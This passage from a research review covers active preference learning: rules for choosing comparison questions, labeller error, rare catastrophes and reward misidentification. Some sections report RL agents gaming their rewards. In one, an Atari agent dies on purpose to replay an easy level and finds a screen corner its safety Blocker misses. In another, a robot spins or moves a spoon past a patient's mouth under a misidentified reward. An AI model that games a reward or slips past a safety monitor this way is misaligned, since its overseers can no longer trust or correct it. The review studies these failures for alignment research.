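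Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By this standard, InfoMax and double Thompson sampling were worse than random for training the language model, while both new rules were clearly better. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 chosen comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

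Melikidze and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, used a language model to supply the labels. It scored each reply from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the reply with the higher average counted as the preferred one. They also tuned the selection rules, which would be hard for a team with only a few thousand human labels. Their gains held across four sets of prompts and two alternatives to DPO, although random questions did much better with those alternatives once the dataset was large.

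About two-thirds of DeltaUCB's advantage over random questions came from one of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the replies. DeltaUCB scored 0.016 higher than random questions on grade-school maths and 0.003 lower on following precise instructions.

### Why large gaps can help

These results seem to contradict the statistics of reward learning, where nearly certain answers carry little information, as Liu and colleagues also point out. But DPO has a different purpose. It trains the language model to make the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, so it matters a great deal whether each answer is right.

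Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller picks the better of two replies 55% of the time if their true rewards differ by 0.2, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. At the start of DPO training, every answer has equal weight, so each wrong answer cancels a right one, and 100 comparisons have the same net effect as about 10 right answers in the first case and 90 in the second.

DeltaQwen takes this further and asks nobody which reply is better. It always pairs a reply from a 32-billion-weight model with one from a 0.6-billion-weight model, and assumes the larger model's reply is better. This gave the best language model of all. Training can therefore benefit from the contrast between two replies, if it is large enough, even when the label adds no information. But DeltaQwen produced the worst reward model by far and did much worse with the two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues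 attribute this to the narrow range of its replies, because they always come from the same two models.

The language models in this study were also trained on differences they had not yet learned, because a separate reward model measured the gap between replies and DPO training began only after the dataset was complete. Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large gaps, but they measured the gap with the model they were training. A large gap therefore meant that the model had already learned to favour one reply, so their rule does not reliably find differences that are new to the model.

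### Choosing by the expected change in the model

Another approach chooses questions by how an answer would change the model's weights. *ActiveDPO* (2025) repeatedly generates pairs of replies with the current model, selects a batch, asks a person to label it, and trains the model with DPO. It describes each pair by the direction in which training on it would move the weights, and favours pairs whose directions differ from those of pairs already labelled, much as optimal design does.

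Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, extend this to models that must satisfy several aims, such as being helpful and harmless. A question consists of a pair of replies and one aim. Its score is

$$|q - p_k| \times \text{novelty}_k$$

where $q$ is the probability with which the language model currently favours the first reply, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer it for aim $k$. Novelty measures how different the change in weights would be from earlier ones for the same aim.

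For example, the language model might favour the first reply with a probability of 0.6, while the predicted probabilities are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so if novelty is equal, the learner asks which reply is less harmful. If $q$ and $p_k$ are both 0.5, the score is zero, even though the answer is as uncertain as possible. Either answer would still change the model, but the changes would cancel out on average.

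Vu and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 9 billion weights on three datasets with two, four or five aims. In each of six rounds, the model wrote three replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and each rule for choosing questions received 300 labels from reward models used in place of people. Their rule chose its first 300 questions at random, because its predictions of the answers were useless until it had been trained on some labels.

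The new rule earned a higher average reward than random questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on the dataset with two aims, where the 9-billion-weight model's reward was 9.37 with random questions and 10.72 with the new rule. All gains on the other two datasets were below 1%. The published error margins cover repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs, so some of these small gains may be due to chance.

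The same experiments give little support to older rules. ActiveDPO did no better than random questions in eight of the nine combinations. This is weaker evidence than an independent replication, because it comes from a paper that introduced a competing rule and tested ActiveDPO in a setting with several aims, which it was not designed for. Another rule, which chose pairs by uncertainty, beat random questions in four of the nine.

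Vu and colleagues also found that the learner benefits from questions on which the aims conflict. When they excluded pairs in which one reply was better for one aim and worse for another, the average reward fell in all nine combinations. Such pairs made up between 29% and 80% of the pairs their rule selected, depending on the dataset and the round. A model can't agree with both aims on such a pair, so at least one answer is likely to change the model.

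### Asking users what they want

Language models can also ask their users directly. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that asks a new user five questions before answering a request. It chooses from 15 topics, such as how much detail or humour the user would like, and the average user cares about two to four of them. If a user cares about three, five topics picked at random include one of these on average and miss all three about 26% of the time.

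Bose and colleagues found that random questions worked almost as well as chosen ones. They compared four adaptive rules for choosing questions, two based on mutual information and two on entropy, in four subject areas with simulated users. A language model used a five-point scale to rate how well the final answers suited each user. In every area, the four rules scored within 0.04 points of one another, and random questions scored 0.01 points below the best rule.

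The assistant did well with random questions because it had learned from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. A user who rejects a chatty tone probably likes formal definitions, so the assistant can infer the second preference without asking. When Bose and colleagues removed these correlations, further questions improved the answers only slowly. Five chosen questions still did as well as six random ones, but the sixth question added so little that this saving is consistent with the tiny difference in ratings.

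### Do the results conflict?

The studies agree about most of the rules they tested. Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing uncertain or top-rated pairs produced worse language models than asking random questions, and Vu and colleagues found that neither of the older rules they tested consistently beat random selection. The studies disagree mainly about large gaps in quality, where Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues found opposite results.

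Much of this difference could come from the candidates. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve, the best and worst of three replies differ by about 1.5 times as much as a random pair, and the best and worst of 30 differ by about 3.6 times as much. Using many different models widens the differences further, because some models are much weaker than others. A rule that selects for contrast can therefore pick pairs that differ more from the replies of 30 models than from a few replies by one model.

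The random baselines also differ. Oh and colleagues drew random pairs from the current model's own replies, so each answer was about something the model was likely to write. Hu and colleagues had found a similar advantage in asking robots' teachers about the robots' recent behaviour. Melikidze and colleagues drew random pairs from other models' replies, so their random questions lacked this advantage.

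Better predictions of preferences are weak evidence that a rule for choosing questions will lead to better replies. Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection on existing human judgments, and the rules by Cercola and colleagues beat it with a simulated judge, but both tests measured how well a model predicted preferences. Melikidze and colleagues found that InfoMax was slightly better than random selection by such a measure but worse for training the language model.

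### An experiment to decide between them

A decisive experiment would compare choosing pairs of replies at random, choosing those with predicted odds closest to even, and choosing those with the largest gap predicted by a separate reward model. It would test each rule with the same prompts and the same number of human labels on two pools of candidates, one with replies only from the model in training and one with replies from many models. A further version would train on the large-gap pairs with the reward model's predictions as labels instead of human ones.

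People who had not supplied labels would then compare the trained models' replies to new prompts. If they prefer one model's replies 53% of the time, detecting that preference four times out of five takes about 2,200 comparisons, more than the 1,800 labels Vu and colleagues gave each rule. Each rule would also need several training runs, since one collapsed run can outweigh any benefit from better questions.

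*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) moves towards such a test. It compares random, entropy-based and design-based rules for selecting questions against a reference fitted only to human feedback, and measures how well each result predicts human choices that the learner has not seen. However, language models still answer the selected questions, so the paper tests whether the results suit people but not whether selecting questions is worthwhile when people answer them.

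If random questions did as well as the large-gap rule in the first pool but worse in the second, the difference between the candidate pools would explain the apparent conflict. If the large-gap rule worked as well without human labels as with them, the benefit would come from training on contrasting replies, and the learner could reserve human labels for questions whose answers it cannot predict.

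## Whether the person can answer the chosen question

Questions whose answers a learner can't predict are often hard for people too. When several reward models disagree about which of two clips is better, the clips may be almost equally good, or they may show behaviour so odd that nobody knows how to judge it. Rules that select for uncertainty tend to pick both kinds of pair, so the person may have to guess.

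### How much information errors destroy

If a person picks the worse of two clips with probability $e$, their answer gives at most $1 - H(e)$ bits of information about which clip is better, where $H$ is the entropy formula used earlier. This limit is 1 bit if they are never wrong, 0.53 bits if they are wrong 10% of the time, and 0.12 bits if they are wrong 30% of the time. Picking out one reward function from 1,000 equally likely ones would therefore take at least 19 comparisons at a 10% error rate and 84 at a 30% error rate.

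The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Some errors are slips, such as pressing the wrong key, which happen no matter how different the clips are. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which is an error of this kind. Half of those answers are right by chance, so 5% of all answers are wrong. Other errors become more common as the clips get closer in quality, as the Bradley-Terry formula describes. The table shows the effect of each kind of error on its own.

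| Difference in total reward | Wrong answers, slips only | Bits | Wrong answers, Bradley-Terry only | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.71 | 45% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 | 27% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.71 | 5% | 0.72 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single answer about a near-tie gives almost no information, but if people only made slips, near-ties would be as useful to ask about as any other pair.

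People seem to make the second kind of error. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips of simulated robots whose true returns differed by a small, medium or large amount. The larger the difference, the more questions people were willing to answer and the more often they were right. The participants were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so people new to the tasks would probably find the close pairs at least as hard.

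### A score that identical clips maximise

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced a popular rule for choosing comparisons, *volume removal*, in 2017. The learner begins with many possible reward functions, each with the same weight. After an answer, it multiplies each function's weight by the probability that the function gave to that answer. The rule picks the question that should remove the most weight in total. If the functions give clip A an average probability of $\bar p$, the expected share removed is

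$$\bar p(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\bar p = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

This is highest when $\bar p$ is 0.5, so for two clips the rule ranks questions in the same order as entropy does.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that showing the person the same trajectory twice maximises the volume removal score. Every reward function gives identical trajectories even odds, so any answer removes half the total weight, the maximum possible. But the answer halves every function's weight, so it gives no information about which one is right. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at some other question that scores well.

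Their example is a robot that picks up plates and has to learn how fast the user wants it to move. The preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the robot might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the range in half, but nobody could answer that reliably. Choosing between 2 and 8 also splits the range in half. If each metre per second away from the preferred speed reduces the reward by one unit, and people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, the first question provides about 0.007 bits of information and the second about 0.76, although volume removal scores them equally.

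Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest mutual information, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the robot's. A question that compares identical trajectories then gets the lowest possible score, zero. The calculation takes about as long as the one for volume removal.

They first tested this on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 simulated users. The robot learned faster with mutual information on all four tasks. The users made far fewer mistakes than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

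They then ran a study with 15 people on the driving and tossing tasks and 12 people on a real robot with an arm. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen which question. After each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose.

- On all three tasks, participants found the mutual-information questions significantly easier (p < 0.005).
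- They were significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart on the driving and tossing tasks.
- On those same two tasks, they significantly preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the mutual-information questions.

This is good evidence that modelling people's errors makes questions easier without making them less useful. However, the study didn't include random questions, and the rewards depended on only a few hand-picked features. The researchers had also asked participants to rank those features beforehand to keep their answers consistent.

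### Ties that the reward models don't recognise

Ensemble disagreement should avoid identical clips too, because all the models predict even odds for them. But it can select many near-ties. The models soon learn to agree when one clip is much better, so the remaining disagreements are often about clips of similar quality. Neither disagreement nor mutual information can avoid a tie if the models confidently predict different winners.

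Mu and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their simulated teacher declined to answer if the rewards of two clips differed by less than half the average clip's reward. The table shows the share of questions it answered under their own method, CLARIFY, under selection by disagreement, and under a baseline that doesn't use disagreement.

| Task | CLARIFY | Disagreement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
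| Turning a dial | 76% | 32% | 47% |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 13% | 50% |
| Sweeping an object | 69% | 26% | 37% |
| Walking | 47% | 16% | 36% |

Disagreement chose the fewest answerable questions on every task. Even so, in the main results its agents did better than the baseline's on all nine tasks, which suggests that the few answers it got were unusually informative. This comparison is shaky, though, because the paper gives the baseline's success rate at turning the dial as 14% in one place and 57% in another, apparently for the same conditions. The higher figure would put the baseline level with disagreement on that task.

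CLARIFY uses unanswered questions to learn which pairs people can tell apart:

1. The learner asks some random questions and records which ones the person skips.
2. It trains a network that places each clip at a point in space. Training moves two clips apart if the person could choose between them, and together if the person skipped the question. It also moves preferred clips towards one another and away from rejected ones.
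3. For new pairs, it measures the distance between the two clips and favours distances at which the person has usually been able to answer.
4. Among the pairs that remain, it asks about those on which the reward models disagree most.

In a test on the walking task, the researchers again acted as the human labellers and answered 100 questions in each of three runs per method. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of those chosen by disagreement. When they did answer, they agreed with the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with disagreement. Given these rates, each question asked could yield at most 0.28 bits of information with CLARIFY and 0.04 with disagreement. The average return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement.

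Labellers may have given some of the "wrong" answers because they followed the instructions rather than because they judged poorly. They had to pick the robot that stood more stably and consider speed only if both were equally stable, whereas the true reward combines such qualities in one number.

Asking only the clearest questions is also a mistake. When Mu and colleagues chose pairs purely by how likely they were to be distinguishable, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% at turning the dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping. They suspect that the questions became too similar. Also, the reward model can probably already predict the answers to very clear questions.

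Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, instead look for clips whose movements differ visibly, assuming that these are easier to compare. Their learner draws random pairs of clips of a robot arm and keeps the 30% with the most movement, so that the person doesn't have to judge an arm that barely moves. It then picks the remaining pairs whose main directions of movement differ most. The statistical method it uses finds the line along which the arm moved but not which way it went, so the program may treat two identical movements as opposites unless it corrects for this.

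On six simulated tasks, adding SENIOR to two existing methods raised average success from 54% to 97% for one and from 53% to 86% for the other. SENIOR also changes how the agent explores, but choosing questions by movement helped on its own. However, a program answered the questions using the true reward, so the gains can't have come from making questions easier to answer. Clips with a lot of movement may instead give the reward model more information about tasks such as opening a door. Performance fell sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong on two tasks, which shows that correct answers matter.

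### Answers that the learner can't use

Sometimes a person can answer a question but the learner can't use the answer. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this in visual question answering, where a program answers questions about pictures. They tried eight active learning methods, including entropy, BALD and k-centre selection, with five models and four datasets. The methods generally did no better than choosing examples at random, and sometimes did worse.

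To find out why, they recorded how confident each model was in the correct answer to each example during training, and how much that confidence varied. For some examples, confidence stayed low throughout, so the model never learned them. Many of these fell into recognisable groups. Some questions required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a car, and others required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a blanket means. Others were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?", which can have several correct answers.

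Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups *collective outliers*. The active learning methods tended to select them because the models stayed uncertain about them, so much of the labelling budget went on examples the models learned nothing from. When the experimenters removed outliers from the pool, active learning needed significantly fewer labels.

BALD's failure matters because BALD is a mutual-information score, designed to ignore noise. But it measures noise using the model's own predictions. A model that can't read may have many guesses about the word on a car, and BALD counts this as a lack of knowledge that more labels will fix. The same could happen in reward learning if a robot's camera is too blurred to show whether a contract is signed. The person would answer correctly each time, but the answers would look inconsistent to the robot, and it might keep asking.

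This study used labels from existing datasets and didn't involve rewards, so it doesn't show how often this problem occurs in reward learning.

### Clip length and ways to decline

People need some context before they can judge a clip, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips that didn't take people extra time to make sense of. But clips of one to two seconds may have been too short for Qbert, a game of hopping around a pyramid. An agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, and the researchers suspect the clips were confusing.

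Comparing much longer clips would take a lot of a person's time. Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues, who used short clips, collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

More context doesn't help if the reward depends on something invisible. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, which viewers can't see, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. Their clips also usually began in different situations, so a person might have to compare good play from a bad position with poor play from a good one.

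When a question is too hard, people need a way to avoid guessing. "About equal" means that the two clips have similar rewards, so the learner should move its predictions closer together, whereas "can't tell" may only mean that a clip was confusing. If the learner recorded "can't tell" as a tie, it would learn that a confusing clip is as good as the one beside it. Christiano and colleagues therefore discarded "can't tell" answers, while Ni and colleagues record incomparable clips as ties.

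Bıyık and colleagues add "about equal" to the usual formula through a threshold $\delta$, which represents the smallest difference a person can notice. The probability of choosing clip A becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + S_B - S_A}}$$

The formula for B is the same with the clips swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With $\delta = 1$ and two equally good clips, the person chooses each clip 27% of the time and says "about equal" the other 46% of the time. If the clips differ by 1, the share of wrong choices falls from 27% to 12%.

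In simulations, letting people answer "about equal" reduced mistakes and helped the robot learn faster. To test whether the faster learning came only from avoiding mistakes, Bıyık and colleagues discarded the "about equal" answers. Learning slowed on three of the four tasks, so the answers themselves were useful. Without this option, the robot could discover a tie only after many answers to the same question split evenly.

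### Fatigue and when to stop

Every question takes time, and people may answer less carefully as they tire. If someone's error rate rises from 10% to 20% over a long session, the most information each answer can carry falls from 0.53 bits to 0.28, so the learner needs almost twice as many answers.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from the mutual information of each question $Q$. The cost could reflect the time it takes to answer, or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot stops asking once no question is worth its cost. They prove that the robot loses nothing by looking only one question ahead, because answers overlap in what they reveal, so a series of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. This differs from the value of information, where two answers may be useful together even if neither is useful alone.

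They also tested a penalty that was smaller for questions in which the two options differ mainly in one feature, such as speed, because people may find these easier to interpret. The stopping rule came close to the best achievable balance of information and penalty, but only with simulated users. It also assumes that the person's error rate stays the same, so it doesn't account for the main effect of fatigue. The study with real people was too short to measure that effect.

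### Choosing whom to ask

Some people answer more reliably than others, so the learner can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each person a reliability $\beta$, which multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the rewards of two replies differ by 1, someone with $\beta = 2$ picks the worse one 12% of the time, and someone with $\beta = 0.5$ does so 38% of the time.

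The most reliable person isn't the best choice for every question. In optimal design, the information an answer gives about the size of a reward difference is proportional to $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $\beta$ is the person's reliability and $p$ is the probability that they pick the first reply. If two replies are equally good, the more reliable person's answer gives 16 times as much information. If the replies differ by 3, the less reliable person's answer gives almost four times as much. The more reliable person would nearly always choose the better reply whether the difference was 3 or 6, while the less reliable person's error rate depends more on the size of the difference. A learner should therefore choose the question and the person together.

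A person's reliability can also depend on the topic. A doctor may judge medical advice well but computer code poorly. Liu and colleagues note that many methods assume one level of reliability for everything. They describe a more recent method that lets reliability vary by context and uses D-optimal design to select both the comparisons and the people.

Preferring people who seem reliable is risky if the model assumes that everyone shares the same values. Someone who consistently wants something different would then look careless, so the learner would ask that person less often and learn mostly what the majority wants. Liu and colleagues argue that designers must first decide whose preferences they want to learn, such as those of an average user, a particular group or each individual.

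### When modelling the person's errors is enough

Defenders of uncertainty-based rules can reply that mutual information already solves the problem, because it subtracts the noise in people's answers. Bıyık and colleagues support this with data from real participants. They are right if people's errors depend mainly on how close the options are, the learner can represent the differences that people care about, and its uncertainty estimates are reasonably good. A driving task with a few known features nearly meets these conditions.

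A question's estimated value can be too high if the question is hard for a reason that the model of the person leaves out. Suppose two clips show a robot thrashing on the floor in different ways. One reward model predicts that the first clip is better by 3, and another predicts that the second is better by 3. Under Bradley-Terry, the answer appears to provide 0.72 bits of information. If people find both clips baffling and are wrong 40% of the time, it provides at most 0.03 bits. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person, and suggest learning that model for each user.

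The learner could estimate how often a person answers wrongly by asking some questions twice. If errors are independent, a person who is wrong 10% of the time will give the same answer twice in 82% of cases, while one who is wrong 30% of the time will do so in 58%. The learner could make this estimate for each kind of clip without knowing the right answers, then ask fewer questions about the kinds that people judge badly. The repeats would have to be far enough apart that people didn't remember their first answers. They also wouldn't reveal a consistent misunderstanding, because someone who misreads a clip the same way each time would appear perfectly reliable.

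## Rare events and the limits of a few answers

Even a person who never makes a mistake gives at most one bit of information per yes-or-no answer, so $N$ answers can distinguish at most $2^N$ reward functions. If each of 1,024 states is either good or bad and the learner can't infer any state's value from the others, there are $2^{1024}$ possible reward functions, and the learner has to ask about every state.

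Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots learned from 700 comparisons because a neural network tends to give similar states similar rewards. Assumptions like this one fill in the rewards that the answers don't determine. They work well when the reward changes smoothly, but badly when one state is disastrous and similar states are harmless.

### A threshold and a single bad state

Suppose a robot has to learn how close it may come to people, and there are 1,024 possible distances, ordered from nearest to farthest. Every distance beyond some threshold is acceptable. The robot asks about the middle distance, discards half the range, and repeats this with the remaining half until it finds the threshold, which takes 10 questions.

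Now suppose that exactly one of 1,024 states is bad and that nothing distinguishes it beforehand. If the robot asks about one state at a time, it needs about 512 questions on average, and no selection rule can do better than a random order. Its first answer provides about 0.011 bits instead of 1, because the answer is almost certain to be "fine".

The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in 2005 that this difficulty also occurs in problems with a simple structure. Suppose cases lie on a circle and a straight line separates the good ones from the bad ones. If the line cuts off only a small slice, containing a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases, the learner may need about $1/\varepsilon$ answers to find it. There are about $1/\varepsilon$ slices that don't overlap, and an answer of "fine" for a case in one of them doesn't rule out the others. For a slice of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 answers,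 compared with about 10 to locate a threshold to the same precision. Choosing the questions does little to shorten the search for the slice, but once the learner has found a case in it, it can find the edges quickly by halving.

If the robot could ask whether any state in a group is bad, it could halve the group each time and find the bad state in 10 questions. A clip is a small group of states. With 25 states per clip, 41 clips cover all 1,024 states, so the robot would find the bad clip after about 21 questions and the bad state after about 5 more. Using clips only works if the person notices one bad moment among 25 steps and the robot can produce a clip of each group.

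### When the event never reaches the pool

The search examples assume that the learner can ask about any state, but most learners can ask only about what they have recorded and drawn into the candidate pool. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a given event, and the pool contains 100 random pairs, or 200 clips. The chance that none of them shows the event is $0.999^{200}$, or 82%. The pool needs about 3,000 clips to have a 95% chance of including it.

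A larger pool takes more computing time but no human time, so a learner can often score everything it has recorded. In Clarke's gridworld with lava, choosing questions worked because the pool contained a few informative clips. But the pool can't include events that have never happened, and a recorded event still needs a high score before anyone sees it.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, estimated how much human time it takes to collect examples of rare catastrophes. In their experiments, a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person and took over. The human time needed is

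$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see.

The safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to collect examples of its remaining failures. In the game Pong, the experimenters counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. Each judgment took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough, so collecting them took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid that area, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days.

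The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed because dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level and score more points. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could get killed by waiting in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. A situation missing from the examples can therefore matter more than its original rarity suggests, because training may lead the agent to it.

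Saunders and colleagues suggest asking for human attention only near danger or in unfamiliar places. A filter that discarded 99% of the safe observations would cut the 110 days to about one. But it must keep every new kind of catastrophe, which is hard to check. To be 95% confident that a filter misses at most 1% of catastrophes, they would have to test it on about 300 catastrophes without a miss, more than twice as many catastrophes as the Blocker needed for Pong.

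Finding the event once may not be enough either. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were free to cause it. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because, as catastrophes became rare, further training overwrote what the network had learned about them. Even after an agent mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. A reward model can retrain on its old answers, but the agent also needs to keep encountering the consequences of those answers.

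### Reward models that agree and are wrong

Rules based on uncertainty miss mistakes that the reward models share. Models with such mistakes can still score well on a test that resembles their training data, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, with 52,326 comparisons each from a simulated teacher, and then trained agents on the learned rewards.

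| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failed behaviour higher scores than the successful behaviour, so the agents' training was not at fault. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and spinning made the robot move far faster than in any of them.

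In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front. As a simplified example, let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth, positive numbers in front of it and negative numbers behind the head. The true reward is $-|x|$, but the model learned something closer to $-x$. The two rewards give the same ranking in every comparison where the spoon stays in front. At $x = -10$, behind the head, the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth.

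If every model in an ensemble learned $-x$, their predictions would agree everywhere and the learner would never ask. If some learned $-|x|$, the predictions would differ for spoons behind the head, but this would not show up in a pool with no such clips. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar ambiguity in CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can confuse getting the coin with running to the right. If people judged clips only from these levels, their answers would fit both goals equally well, whichever clips the learner chose.

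More accurate reward models were not reliably safer. When the teacher sometimes erred or skipped questions, test accuracy stayed high while the agents' performance collapsed. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than another that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

The teacher answered all these comparisons before the agents were trained. Asking about the agent's current behaviour should expose a mistake like this if it is common, since clips of the feeding robot would soon show the spoon behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues also recommend collecting answers repeatedly or actively, to separate what causes reward from what merely accompanies it. But the robot has to make the mistake before anyone can judge a recording of it.

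### When a wrong majority trains the model

A language model can reinforce its own mistakes in a similar way. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems without giving them the correct answers. Each model wrote several solutions to a problem, and the researchers treated the most common final answer as right. Performance rose at first, then fell sharply as the most common answers became less accurate. Each time a wrong answer was the most common, training made the model more likely to give it again. Training remained stable when the researchers left out problems whose most common answer was wrong.

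The learner could then request the correct answer to 20% of the problems. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on six sets of maths problems for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights.

| Correct answers used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
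| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing problems by entropy did no better than choosing them at random in two of the three cases, and neither method clearly beat training without any correct answers. One reason is that entropy is low whenever most solutions agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer. If 14 of 16 solutions give the same wrong answer and the other two share a different one, the entropy is only 0.54 bits. If the solutions to another problem split 8, 4 and 4, it is 1.5 bits. The learner therefore asks about the second problem and trains on the wrong answer to the first.

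CARE, the paper's own method, uses the correct answers received so far to train two small classifiers. One predicts whether the majority answer is right, and the other predicts how much a correction would change the training signal, which depends on whether any of the solutions are correct. Suppose six of eight solutions give the same wrong answer and the other two are right. Training on the majority answer moves the model in exactly the opposite direction from training on the correct one. If all eight are wrong, the correction only prevents harmful training, because there is no correct solution to reinforce. By the paper's measure, the correction is worth twice as much in the first case.

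Choosing better questions explains only part of CARE's advantage. CARE also leaves problems out of training when their majority answer looks unreliable, while the rules based on entropy and random choice kept training on them. The experimenters tested a rule that knew in advance exactly how much each correction would change the signal but still trained on the remaining majority answers. It scored 22.8, 35.0 and 39.5 on the three models, below CARE in each case. A learner that can't ask about every doubtful case may therefore gain more by not training on the rest.

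The labels here were correct answers to maths problems, which are less ambiguous than people's judgments of behaviour. CARE's classifiers also learn to recognise confident mistakes from earlier examples, so they have little basis for flagging a rare event that resembles none of those examples.

### Harm that the clip doesn't show

Even when asked about a harmful event, a person sometimes gives the wrong answer because the clip doesn't show what makes the event harmful. Someone who sees the office robot put a sheet of paper in the recycling will say this is fine, unless the clip shows that the paper is a signed contract.

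The harm can also come so long after its cause that no short clip contains both. Saunders and colleagues note that when an agent loses a point in Pong, it often made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and nothing it did just before the loss could have prevented it. They therefore limited their experiments to catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment.

A person's answers sometimes depend on information the reward model doesn't have. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, although the simulated teacher's answers still took it into account. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the robot failed because the reward model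 couldn't learn the task without information about the food.

Choosing different clips doesn't solve these problems. The designers have to give the person a longer recording or a report of what happened afterwards, and give the reward model the information the person's judgment depends on.

### Exploring before asking

If the pool lacks important events, the agent can explore widely before the learner asks anything. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove that this can work with few questions. Their agent first explores without any reward, seeking out parts of the environment it knows little about. The learner then selects a batch of recorded actions, and a person says whether each was good or bad.

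The learner chooses the next action by considering all the reward functions it allows, not just a few trained models. It picks the action on which two of these functions could differ most while still nearly agreeing on the actions already selected. In the feeding example, $-x$ and $-|x|$ would both be allowed, and the learner would ask about a spoon behind the head if exploration had produced one.

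Ignoring logarithms, the number of questions is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. The margin $\Delta$ describes how reliable the person is. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time on every question has a margin of 0.3. At 60%, the margin is 0.1 and the bound is nine times as large.

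The bound does not depend on how complicated the environment is or how close the agent must come to the best policy. In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while a learner that did not choose its questions needed about 200.

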